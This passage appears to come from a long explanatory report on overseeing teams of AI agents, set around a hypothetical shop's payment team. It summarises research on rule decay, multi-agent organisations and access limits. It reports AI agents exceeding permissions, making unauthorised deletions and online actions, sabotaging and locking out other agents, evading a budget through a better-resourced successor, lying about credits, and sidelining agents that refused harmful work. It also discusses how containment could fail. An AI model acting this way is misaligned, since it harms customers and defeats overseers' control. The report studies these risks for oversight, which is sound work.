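V is the group's total error, and X₁ to X₁₀ are the individual agents' guesses, adjusted for the target. I(A; B) is the number of bits of information that A provides about B. If S is positive, the group's current error provides more information about its next error than the separate contributions of the individual guesses combined. Agents that duplicate one another's information lower S, so a negative value doesn't rule out synergy.

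Groups showed some synergy under all three prompts, but under the first two, the combined guesses of any three agents were typically almost no help in predicting the group's next error. The third prompt added one sentence, which made the group's behaviour more coordinated and predictable. The combined guesses now helped predict the next error, and agents settled into more distinct roles.

It did not make the groups significantly more successful. Neither synergy nor redundancy (information that agents share) predicted a group's success on its own, but their combination did. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) concludes that performance improves only when both are present. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because successful groups may have differed in other ways, and the estimated indirect benefit of the third prompt was too uncertain to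 rule out zero. The pattern was similar in three other capable models, but Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate, and some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless loops of reasoning about the ambiguous feedback. A prompt like the third might help the payment team's agents divide up the work. Riedl's game had no safety limit, so it can't show whether a better coordinated team would respect one.

### Does a written procedure help?

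Many companies would respond to these problems by writing a longer rulebook. In *When Agent Governance Helps*, Johnson and Naimi (2026) tested whether that improves a capable agent's work or only restricts it. They condensed a framework for governing AI organisations into a procedure of about 5,200 characters, which included kinds of decision that agents must leave to people, and put it before the task in CHI-Bench, a test with 75 healthcare cases. The cases cover requests for an insurer's approval (prior authorisation), the insurer's review of such requests, and care management. The agent handles each case using simulated hospital and insurance software, 87 tools and a handbook of 1,290 documents, and is graded on the final state of the records.

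The procedure's benefit depended on the model and the kind of case. With the procedure, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 10 of 25 prior-authorisation cases instead of 6, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi 2.7-code each solved 8 instead of 3. GPT-5.6-sol solved 7 either way. On insurers' reviews, Gemini's average partial credit fell by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For Qwen3.6, a smaller model, the full procedure lowered average partial credit from 0.431 to 0.393. The agent's usual mistake had been to move on without checking its changes. A single sentence telling it to reread every change and confirm that the system had saved it raised the average to 0.590. With that instruction, it solved 4 of 20 cases instead of 2, but chance could explain the difference.

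Johnson and Naimi's explanation is that a model has to keep track of the procedure while it does the task, and a weak model has little spare capacity for this. *The Harness Effect* (2026) found a similar pattern with software that organises agents' work. Stronger models gained more from the software, and Qwen 3.6 did slightly worse with it. That comparison covers only six models, and spare capacity doesn't explain why GPT-5.6-sol gained nothing.

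A more specific text worked better than the general procedure. For each case, Johnson and Naimi wrote a definition of done, which stated what complete work must contain according to the case's own policy and published standards. They kept the hidden answers out of the definition.

| Instructions for Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior-authorisation cases solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| The task only | 6 |
| General procedure | 10 |
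| General procedure and general advice on decisions | 12 |
| The same, with a definition of done for each case | 17 |

Each figure comes from one attempt per case. The researchers had also refined the definitions after seeing failures on the same 25 cases, so new cases would probably show a smaller gain. The experiment gave prompts to individual agents and did not test a group or enforce any rule. It shows that written governance can improve an agent's work, but provides little evidence about whether it would hold a group of agents to a limit.

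One of Johnson and Naimi's rewordings is directly relevant to the payment team. The original procedure required agents to bring each case to its correct final status and never leave a decision blank. When a tool recommended submitting a request that should have been held back, this wording added to the pressure to submit. Giving the agent permission to override the tool made no difference. But rewriting the passage to name refusing, gathering more information and escalating as equally complete outcomes raised the score on one difficult case from 0 to a perfect 1. The payment target creates similar pressure, because an agent can read every unpaid order as unfinished work.

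### How much to specify

The evidence supports minimal critical specification for methods. Long instructions on how to work sometimes hindered the work, while a description of the finished result helped. But a goal can also be too vague, as ISE's vision statement was for its teams, and agents may supply the missing details in a way the overseer would have rejected.

Detailed rules have the opposite weakness, because they miss cases that nobody foresaw. An agent forbidden to retry an unconfirmed charge could obey the rule but email the customer a new payment link, and the customer could still pay twice. The shop could add a rule about links, but agents would find other gaps. The shop could instead state the purpose, that no customer may pay twice for one order. This covers more cases but relies on the agents to recognise them. None of the experiments above compared a rule with and without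 its purpose, so the shop would have to test both versions. Writing a rule down may also achieve little in itself. In one simulated market, a written ban on collusion had no reliable effect.

For the few limits that are essential, the experiments give clearer guidance on how to keep them alive:

| What researchers did with a rule | What happened |
|---|---|
| Marked it as important (Wang and colleagues) | In one test, summaries kept it 38% of the time instead of 24% |
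| Restated it once after the summary (Wang and colleagues) | Sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100 |
| Kept all rules in a separate list (Wang and colleagues) | The list held 90 to 95% of rules, while ordinary summaries kept 1 to 12% |
| Reinserted it after every summary (*Governance Decay*) | Violations fell from 30% to 0% |
| Passed an unmet requirement on directly (Sun and colleagues) | Every requirement kept its force |

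Emphasis helped least, because the summariser could still drop the rule. The stronger methods stored the rule outside the summary. An even simpler method is to put rules in the system prompt, which many systems don't summarise. *Governance Decay* found no loss for rules placed there. The shop could put its limit in the system prompt, but it would have to do so for every agent, because a subagent doesn't automatically receive the lead agent's instructions.

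*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) proposes stricter handoffs, in which the system signs each of the user's requirements separately, records where it came from and checks the final decision against it. A signature can show that nobody altered a requirement, but an agent may still misread it.

On this evidence, the shop should rewrite its instruction roughly as follows:

> Cut failed payments from 4% to 2% of orders by the end of the month. Count a payment as failed only when the bank confirms the failure. No customer may pay twice for one order. If the bank has not replied, leave the order open and report it. Doing so is acceptable even if the team misses the target.

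The new version is longer, but it contains no instructions for repairing the software. The last three sentences belong word for word in every agent's system prompt, though an agent can still disregard them. In Wang and colleagues' inbox test, 13 of 100 sessions ended in deletions even though the user had just repeated the rule. If a double charge would do serious harm, the shop should not rely on wording alone to prevent it.

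## Choosing the agents and dividing the work

The payment team's instruction now states its limit clearly, but the result still depends on which agents receive it and how they split the job. The online shop could give the whole job to one agent or to a team with a lead agent, several programmers and a tester. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models they mainly tested.

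### Twelve tasks with a conflict built in

In each of the 12 tasks, doing harm was an easy way to reach the business goal. In ten of them, an AI consultancy had to write a proposal in response to a client's request. The researchers modelled these requests on enforcement actions by ten US federal agencies. In one, a bank wants to make its consumer lending 25% more profitable within 18 months. Its data show that some customers, often from lower-income households and certain minority communities, bring in 3.2 times as much revenue per dollar lent, because they extend their loans, refinance and pay late fees. In the real case, the lender Countrywide Financial paid $335 million to settle discrimination claims.

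The consultancy's managers, specialists and interns emailed one another in rounds, and an agent called the communication director wrote the final proposal. The single agent received the same request with a list of the consultancy's roles, and had to simulate a discussion among them before writing. Role-playing alone is therefore less likely to explain any difference between the consultancy and the single agent.

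The other two tasks went to an AI software team. A project manager split each task into tickets, and programmers worked on shared code and asked one another for approval. The first task was to build a system that recommends 50 news articles, using data in which false articles tend to get more views. The second was to build one that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

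| Task | Business score | Ethics score |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy proposals | Language models' ratings, on criteria from consulting competitions | Language models' ratings, on criteria adapted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude |
| News recommendation | Total views | Share of false articles among the 50 |
| Sepsis treatment | Average cost per patient | Share of sepsis cases missed |

The researchers converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 as the best. They use "ethics" as shorthand for how well the work fits the developer's published standards, and don't claim to measure ethics more broadly.

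### What one agent and many agents produced

With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent. When asked to help the bank, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and instead proposed transparent loans and financial education. Its proposal scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. An organisation proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans designed to keep them refinancing. It also advised the bank to keep records for its defence against regulators. That proposal scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

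Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the seven-point ethics scale. Refusals account for only about 22% of that gap. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal gets a nearly perfect score, but when Shen and colleagues removed all refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. On a request to help a social media company grow, for example, single agents that did the work averaged 6.53 and organisations 3.41.

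Cautious wording might also have swayed the language models that did the rating, so the researchers had crowdworkers rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which kind of system had written each one. The researchers told the crowdworkers to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for careful language.

| Average ethics rating, from 0 to 1 | Single agent | Organisation |
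|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Language models | 0.85 | 0.42 |

Human raters saw a somewhat smaller gap in the same direction. They agreed only moderately with the language models about individual proposals (a rank correlation of 0.57). Because only one person rated each proposal, the check doesn't show how closely two people would have agreed.

The business ratings deserve more suspicion because no people checked them. Under the criteria, graders had to check whether a proposal had switched to an easier or more ethical problem than the client's. The criteria also favored results within three months, although the bank had asked for 18. The two consultancy scores therefore conflict partly because of how the researchers defined them. The software scores avoid this problem because they come from running the finished code on new data.

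### How the limits got lost

Shen and colleagues looked for the causes in the transcripts. When a manager divided a task, each agent thought mainly about its own part, and limits the manager had not written into the parts tended to be lost. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did the work without considering them. A single agent saw the whole request and always considered the ethics explicitly.

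One pair of runs on the news task shows how far this can go. The task description asked for more than five million views with at most 5% false articles. The single agent's code lowered an article's rank if it looked false:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

This produced 2.7 million views, and 20% of the recommended articles were false. In the organisation, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, while another wrote the ranking:

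score = 0.7 × misinformation + 0.3 × confidence

The program put the highest scores first, so it favoured the articles that looked most false. It got 4.1 million views, and 88% of its articles were false.

The organisation's formula contains no estimate of views, so the agent that wrote it probably wasn't sacrificing truth to get more views. The same formula would work well for a fact-checker who wants to see the most suspicious articles first, and the agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. The ethics score doesn't distinguish such a mistake from a deliberate choice, and either one does the same harm to someone who depends on the software.

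Concerns failed to spread even when an agent raised them. Consultancy agents busy with their own parts ignored emailed warnings and then stopped writing to the senders. They also bypassed agents that refused to take part, so a refusal was unlikely to affect the final proposal. Some agents noticed a harmful idea but only added a caveat or a compliance measure to it. Exclusion had helped enforce the rules at ISE, but in the consultancy it removed agents that were trying to follow a rule.

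Peer approval did not reliably help the software team either. In one run, a programmer worked out a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine to approve it. That agent had built a more balanced method, yet it approved the new strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted. Reviewers usually ran the existing tests and approved the ticket. A team can therefore review everything it produces and still let harmful work through if the reviewers look only for broken code.

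These explanations are plausible, but the transcripts can't prove them. A direct test would give the same organisation the same task twice and write the limits into every part in only one of the runs. The paper's introduction mentions experiments with review-based remedies, but the paper reports no results from them. The best support comes from the experiment by Sun and colleagues described earlier, in which agents stopped treating a requirement as binding when only the handoff changed.

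### Ninety ways to build a consultancy

If splitting the work causes the trouble, a different structure might help. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, each with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some had a central hub, and others were flat or random. They also differed in their mix of roles and in who could email whom. In some versions, all the agents had benign prompts, while in others, some or all had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics.

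The agents' prompts affected the scores more than the organisations' structure did. A larger share of benign agents raised the ethics score and lowered the business score. Organisations with hierarchies or hubs scored slightly worse on both, and changing who could email whom made little difference. Many features varied across only 90 organisations, so small effects could have gone undetected. All 90 also divided the work among specialists, so the results don't show what would happen if every agent could see the whole task.

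Mixing the two kinds of agent gave poor results. The organisations on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other organisation beat on one score without doing worse on the other, all had either only benign agents or only agents told to ignore ethics. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics to a benign group lowered the ethics score without a matching gain in the business score. A shop that added one aggressive agent to a careful payment team for balance might make the team less careful and recover few extra payments.

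In the software tasks, teams of two, four and eight agents all had lower ethics scores (between about 0.75 and 0.85) than a single agent (about 0.95), so using a smaller team would not have avoided the problem. The teams' business scores were higher than the single agent's.

### Does a better model close the gap?

The researchers repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, and the gap between one agent and many looked smaller. To find out whether the new model had improved agents in general or their behaviour in organisations in particular, they fitted this equation to the scores, with an adjustment for the task in the consultancy:

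score = β₁ × many + β₂ × new + β₃ × (many × new)

"Many" is 1 for an organisation and 0 for a single agent. "New" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. β₁ is therefore the gap between an organisation and a single agent on the old model, and β₂ is what the new model changes for a single agent. β₃, the interaction term, is the extra change that the new model brings to an organisation. On the new model, the gap is β₁ + β₃. For consultancy ethics, this is

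−0.483 + 0.438 = −0.045

The 0.483 is roughly the earlier 2.92-point gap (including refusals) converted to the 0-to-1 scale. The next table shows the ethics scores the equation gives, compared with a single Opus 4.1 agent.

| Task | Organisation, Opus 4.1 | Single agent, Opus 4.5 | Organisation, Opus 4.5 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | +0.066 | +0.021 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | +0.024 | +0.017 | 0.007 |
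| News recommendation | −0.142 | +0.213 | +0.071 | 0.142 |

With the new model, the ethics gap between single agents and organisations nearly closed in the consultancy and on the sepsis task, but organisations also lost much of their business advantage. In the consultancy, that advantage fell from 0.550 to 0.062, which leaves little reason to pay for an organisation. On the news task, the new model raised the ethics scores of single agents and organisations by the same amount, so the gap stayed at 0.142. The upgrade was still worthwhile there, because the organisation using the new model scored higher on ethics than the single agent using the old one.

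Although the average gap in the consultancy was small, organisations of Opus 4.5 agents still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores in response to requests about a car plant and about sentiment before an election.

The gap varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4's was about as large as Opus 4.1's. GPT-4.1 had no clear gap, but only because its single agents had low ethics scores too. Organisations of GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails or format them correctly, and single agents did the business tasks better. Anthropic's standards may be a poor test for another company's models, so Shen and colleagues also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's published specification. They found differences on only some requests, including 1.4 points on the bank's. All these models are now old. The gap is a risk that doesn't appear in every group of agents, so an overseer has to test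 for it.

### Who should divide the work?

In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and divided the work themselves. They chose where to look, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. For comparison, independent agents each searched a place the researchers had assigned. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinated group found 266 flaws with 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million.

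About half of the flaws the group found were outside the directories that the independent agents searched. Within those directories, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so an overseer with the budget would do well to use both methods. But searching for flaws is unusually easy to divide, because an agent that misses one doesn't spoil the other agents' work.

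Groups had more trouble when they built a computer game, whose parts depend on one another. The choice of model mattered more than whether the prompt prescribed teams or put one agent in charge as CEO, neither of which made much difference. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often wrote conflicting code and then abandoned it. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. An overseer therefore shouldn't assume that agents will work together as an organisation chart suggests.

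A bad division of work can also turn ordinary agents against one another. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents took one another's changes for deliberate interference and began sabotaging one another, for example by disabling accounts and stopping programs. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The payment team could have a similar conflict if one agent had to reduce failed payments and another disputed charges, since both would try to change the retry code.

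Dividing the information can be as harmful as dividing the tasks. In another test, four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts favouring the better one were split among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on the other models only 17 to 36%. If one payment agent knows that a certain bank never confirms failures, the shop can't rely on that agent to mention it in a discussion.

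### How a group settles on a convention

Agents that work together for long enough also develop habits that nobody assigned. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) studied this with a naming game for 24 agents. Every turn, two randomly picked agents each choose a letter from the same list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent remembers only its own last five turns and doesn't know that it belongs to a group.

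The groups still settled on a common letter, within about 15 rounds on three of the four models. Some letters won much more often than others, even where single agents had shown no preference. To find out why, the researchers reduced the list to Q and M and tracked how often agents on Llama 3.1 chose M:

| Turn | Share choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

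The first two figures are close enough to half that they could be due to chance. An agent almost always kept its letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. The imbalance appeared after two mismatches in a row. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85% of the time, but one that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. From then on, agents met M more often, which made them more likely to choose it, until everyone did.

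A shared preference for a letter is harmless, but a payment team could settle in the same way on what counts as "tested" or how long to wait for a bank. Testing each agent alone would not reveal such a preference, because it arises from the agents' history with one another. A small pilot may not reveal it either. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up in which larger groups became more predictable, until above a certain size every group that agreed chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. The large groups were simulated from each model's measured choices, but the results suggest that a group of five agents may settle on a different convention from a group of 500.

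### How few agents can overturn it

Ashery and colleagues then tested how firmly a group holds on to its convention. They let everyone agree on one letter and added agents that always used the other. If there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. On Llama 3, 2% was enough to overturn the weaker convention, which is one agent in a group of 48. On Llama 2, overturning the stronger convention took 67%, a majority of the group. Groups on Llama 3.1 gave up the weaker convention without any committed agents. A 2018 experiment with people put the threshold at about 25%. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), the researchers added bots to ten groups that had already agreed on a name, and the bots made up 15 to 35% of each group.

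*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared a wider range of models and also found no common threshold. Groups on two models switched at 20%, groups on five needed 30% or more, and groups on two never switched at any share tested. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed that the threshold also depends on the direction of the change. In one case, 3% of the group could switch it from one word to another, while the reverse switch took more than 63%. An overseer therefore can't calculate a safe number of unreliable members in advance, and a group that resists one bad habit may easily adopt another.

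No word in these games is better than another, and the agents earn points only for agreeing. Developers train models to avoid harm, so agents might defend a rule against double-charging customers more firmly than they defend an arbitrary letter. The experiments don't test this, but they do show that a well-behaved majority doesn't guarantee that the group will keep its habits.

### Mixed groups

Most of these experiments used copies of a single model. Real teams often combine a strong model with cheaper ones, which raises the question of which model's habits will spread. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) formed groups of 24 agents, eight from each of three models in the same family. They filled each agent's memory with a meaningless label assigned to its model, then let the agents hear one another's labels.

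In all seven families tested, the strongest model's label won most often. In groups with only two models, the larger one won 67 to 83% of the time. Three models of similar size from different families won 39, 36 and 25% of the time, which is too close to show a clear leader. The researchers attribute the larger models' advantage to their repeating whatever is most common in their memory more consistently, so the other agents keep receiving it. This influence doesn't depend on being right, so if the payment team's strongest model has a bad habit, the cheaper agents may well pick it up.

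Speaking first seems to matter less than one might expect. In *KoAGE* (2026), a study in which agents coined new words, two of the four models proposed 25 of the 31 names that caught on in mixed groups. The agent that proposed the successful name had spoken first in only eight sessions.

An uncooperative agent may cooperate when placed with cooperative ones. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) used a five-player public goods game like the one described earlier. Qwen Plus never contributed anything when it played with copies of itself without communicating. When one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents, cooperation stayed at 99.5% for all 20 rounds, even without a manager to punish anyone. But in mixed groups that included both Qwen and Grok 3 and had no manager, those two models' contributions fell towards zero.

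The improvement looks larger than it is, because the mixed groups could talk and the silent Qwen group could not. Talking alone had raised cooperation among Qwen agents from zero to 62%. The researchers also counted any contribution above zero as cooperation, even one token out of 20. The results do suggest that a group can restrain one selfish member more easily than two.

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) followed agents for much longer, running five simulated towns for up to 15 days. Each town had ten agents and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

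| Model | Actions that broke these rules, single-model town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often when they shared a town with other models as when they had a town to themselves. However, the Grok-only town died out within four days, so the comparison is between runs of different lengths. Each town was also run only once. The increase for Claude amounts to three violations in 8,168 actions, which is too few to show that mixing with worse-behaved agents caused it.

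Differences between agents on the same model are just as informative. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, and the third committed hardly any. An overseer who chose members only by their record of violence would have missed the lying in the all-Claude town. That town had no thefts, violence or arson, but it had the most confirmed lies of any town, mostly from agents that claimed to have run out of credits when they hadn't.

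Another reason to mix models is to avoid shared mistakes. In one uniform group that Anthropic observed, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the code the same name. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (2026) reports that agents in mixed groups behave less alike, with an average similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.85 in uniform groups. The difference disappeared when the prompt no longer told agents who they were and that they had peers.

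Using a variety of agents doesn't always improve the work. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), mixing models made the agents' guesses more diverse, but the groups coordinated no better. The best mix may also depend on circumstances. Simulated groups in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) did better with altruistic members when resources were scarce and with selfish members when resources were plentiful. A tester on a different model might catch an error that a copy of the programmer would also make, but the shop would have to plant known errors to find out.

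### Choosing the payment team

The shop should start by rejecting any model that breaks the payment limit when it works alone. A team is unlikely to correct that fault reliably, and one or two such members may be enough to spread it. A model that behaves well alone can still behave worse in an organisation, so the shop also has to test the complete team, with the same models, roles and number of agents that it plans to use. It should examine the worst runs as well as the average.

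The limit should also guide how the shop divides the work. Charging a customer, retrying a charge and issuing a refund can each look correct while the customer still pays twice. The shop could instead divide the work by bank or country, with one agent handling all three tasks for each. This follows the old sociotechnical advice to keep closely connected problems inside one group. The agents would be somewhat less specialised, and nobody has yet tested whether they would break fewer limits.

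Replacing a model creates a new team, even if the roles have the same names. Flint and colleagues warn that changing models could make a group vulnerable to influences it previously resisted. An upgrade may well improve the team, as it did in the consultancy, but the old test results no longer apply.

Careful selection still can't ensure that the group follows the right member. The consultancy already had agents that recognised the harm, but their colleagues stopped writing to them. An agent added to raise objections could be isolated too, unless the shop also decides who must receive its messages and what must stop until someone answers them.

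## Limiting tools, access and communication

Clear instructions and a careful choice of members still leave each decision to the agents, but an overseer can also restrict what the agents are able to do. Suppose the online shop wants a person to agree to any refund above $200. It could prevent agents from breaking this rule by setting the payment system to reject any refund above $200 that comes from an agent's account. Alternatively, it could leave the agents free to issue refunds and lower the team's score whenever someone later finds one that broke the rule.

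Punishment works only if somebody detects an improper refund, traces it to the right agent and imposes a loss that changes what agents do next. Prevention requires none of these steps, and it stops an agent that misread the rule just as well as one that ignored it. But it also holds up justified refunds, so a customer whom the shop overcharged by $900 has to wait for a person to handle the refund. A limit blocks only the actions it covers, so an agent that can't refund $900 at once may still be able to make five refunds of $180.

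### What each limit rules out

| Limit | Makes impossible | Only makes costly | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Actions that no account in the team may take | Getting an action done through an agent that has the permission | Misuse of permitted actions |
| Separate workspaces | Overwriting another agent's files | Joint work on parts that depend on one another | Clashes when agents combine their work |
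| Spending limits | Spending more than the cap from one account | Long searches and repeated attempts | Cheap actions that do great harm |
| Shared files instead of messages | Private messages through the channels the shop provides | Quick questions and answers | False or incomplete entries that everyone reads |
| Fixed paths between agents | Direct contact between agents with no path | Passing news through other agents | Mistakes by an agent in the middle |

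The "impossible" column is accurate only if the software enforcing the limit has no flaw and the agents have no other way around it. In a group, they often do. For example, a programmer agent that isn't allowed to release code can still get it released if a release agent does so whenever another agent asks. The shop therefore has to check what the agents can do together as well as what each account is allowed to do.

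Spending limits have the same weakness. If each of 50 agents may refund $500 a day, the team can pay out $25,000 a day. Computing budgets can also fail to contain a group. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that in the Hugging Face incident, one agent handed its work to a successor with more resources as its own budget ran down. A cap on the whole team would fix this, but then one agent stuck in a loop could use up everyone's budget.

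Communication is the hardest to limit completely, because agents can pass messages through any place where one can write and another can read, including code comments, file names and error reports. Removing their messaging tool therefore makes coordination slower and easier to inspect, but doesn't prevent it. Separate workspaces that share nothing are a stronger limit. For instance, the three agents that sabotaged one another's rewrites of a program could not have done so from fully separate machines.

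### The case for relying on limited access

Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* argues that restrictions like these can provide most of the oversight. When trying Claude Code, the writer often didn't understand the commands it asked to run, and soon gave it blanket permission for the common ones. This felt reasonably safe because the agent could access only the files in its working directory.

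Under the principle of least privilege, each worker gets only the access that the job requires. Companies can't apply this very strictly to people, because an employee does many different tasks in a week and needs something unexpected for some of them. But a company can create a fresh copy of an agent for every task and put it in its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that contains only what the task needs. Nobody has to watch the copy work, and if the result is bad, the company deletes the copy and tries again.

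The article recommends moving good results out of the sandbox using the checks that software companies already use. Automated tests check for faults, an experienced developer reviews the change, and the company releases it gradually, perhaps to 1% of users at first. Other important decisions follow a similar pattern, in which someone writes a proposal and others review it before anyone carries it out.

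This scheme keeps output approval but moves it to the exit. For the payment team, that would save a lot of labour. If its 10,000 daily actions produce 40 finished changes, and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes

40 × 20 ÷ 480 ≈ 1.7

people, compared with 42 for approving every action at two minutes each. As with the approval of whole plans, though, reviewers could miss a small error.

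The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others warned in 2024 that competition might force companies to cut back on such checks. Understanding AI replies that banks and hospitals already accept slow procedures because their mistakes are so damaging, and that a week spent reviewing the plans for a factory matters little when construction takes months. This argument is convincing for factories but less so for a payment team, whose changes can take effect within seconds and whose rivals may release theirs without review.

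### Work that needs wide access

Some jobs can't be done in a sandbox. An agent that writes retry code can use made-up orders, but an agent that retries real charges needs the live payment system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that even some safety tests need internet access. It also mentions a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. When a task requires access, limiting that access can't block improper use without also blocking proper use.

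Giving each copy one small task also assumes that the work divides neatly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with groups on six kinds of task. Groups with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where one agent could study a company's filings while another read the news. But every kind of group did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent at planning in the game Minecraft. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the ingredients and crafted the object. Groups split these steps among several agents and used much of their computing budget on messages.

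Tasks that involve many tools may also be hard to divide among agents. In a test of office work with 16 tools, groups scored between 11% below and 6% above a single agent. Across all the tests, coordination seemed to hurt performance more when a task had more tools, but this pattern was no longer clear once Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same test. Kim and colleagues gave every agent the same tools, so the experiment shows the drawbacks of dividing the work but not the further drawbacks of withholding tools from some agents.

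Access limits lose more of their force when agents deal with other organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, distinguish three situations:

- One organisation governs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and none can control the whole.
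- Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority.

The payment team starts in the first situation. If its agents begin to settle disputed charges with a bank's agents on a shared platform, it moves into the second. The shop can withdraw its own agents' permission to accept a settlement, but it can't stop the bank's agents from sending a thousand proposals an hour or keeping a record of everything the shop's agents reveal. If customers send shopping agents over the open internet, the shop may not even know who runs them. It can refuse to deal with unknown agents, but it loses those sales. Reid and colleagues offer a framework for analysis and don't measure how often such arrangements fail, but the arrangement itself limits what each organisation can control.

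A more basic objection, which one reader raised in reply to Understanding AI, is that a sandbox holds only an agent that isn't capable enough to break out. The writer admits to not believing in superintelligence. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, agrees with the reader. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and will look for holes if their motives stay the same.

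Cotra's argument applies to relying on containment alone, and it depends on that condition about motives. A limit that a determined agent could break still stops the many agents that just make mistakes. But the argument means an overseer can't take a sandbox's success in holding last year's model as proof that it will hold the next one.

### How communication structure affects errors

An overseer who uses several agents also has to decide who may send messages to whom. Kim and colleagues compared five structures:

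- A single agent does everything.
- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised group, a coordinator hands out tasks and checks the results, and the other agents talk only to the coordinator.
- In a decentralised group, all agents discuss the task with one another.
- A hybrid group has a coordinator and also allows some direct messages.

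The six kinds of task were web research, financial analysis, Minecraft planning, office work, fixing software bugs and running a computer by typed commands. The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released by 2025, and tested 260 combinations of model, structure and task. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so the comparison is fairer than most.

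| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The last column, which has become the study's best-known result, estimates from records of the agents' work how much extra computing coordination failures caused. Its figures suggest that errors grow 17.2 times among independent agents and only 4.4 times under a coordinator, which Kim and colleagues explain by the coordinator's checks, but independent agents did not give 17 times as many wrong answers. It is unclear what their 17.2 represents, because independent agents don't coordinate and the study lists no coordination failures for them.

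The share of failed tasks is easier to interpret. Kim and colleagues divide a group's failure rate by a single agent's, and report that the result is about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the table give

independent: (1 − 0.370) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.630 ÷ 0.534 ≈ 1.18

centralised: (1 − 0.463) ÷ (1 − 0.466) = 0.537 ÷ 0.534 ≈ 1.01

Independent agents therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while centralised groups failed about as often as a single agent. Once the researchers accounted for the other measures of coordination in their statistical analysis, error growth did not help explain success.

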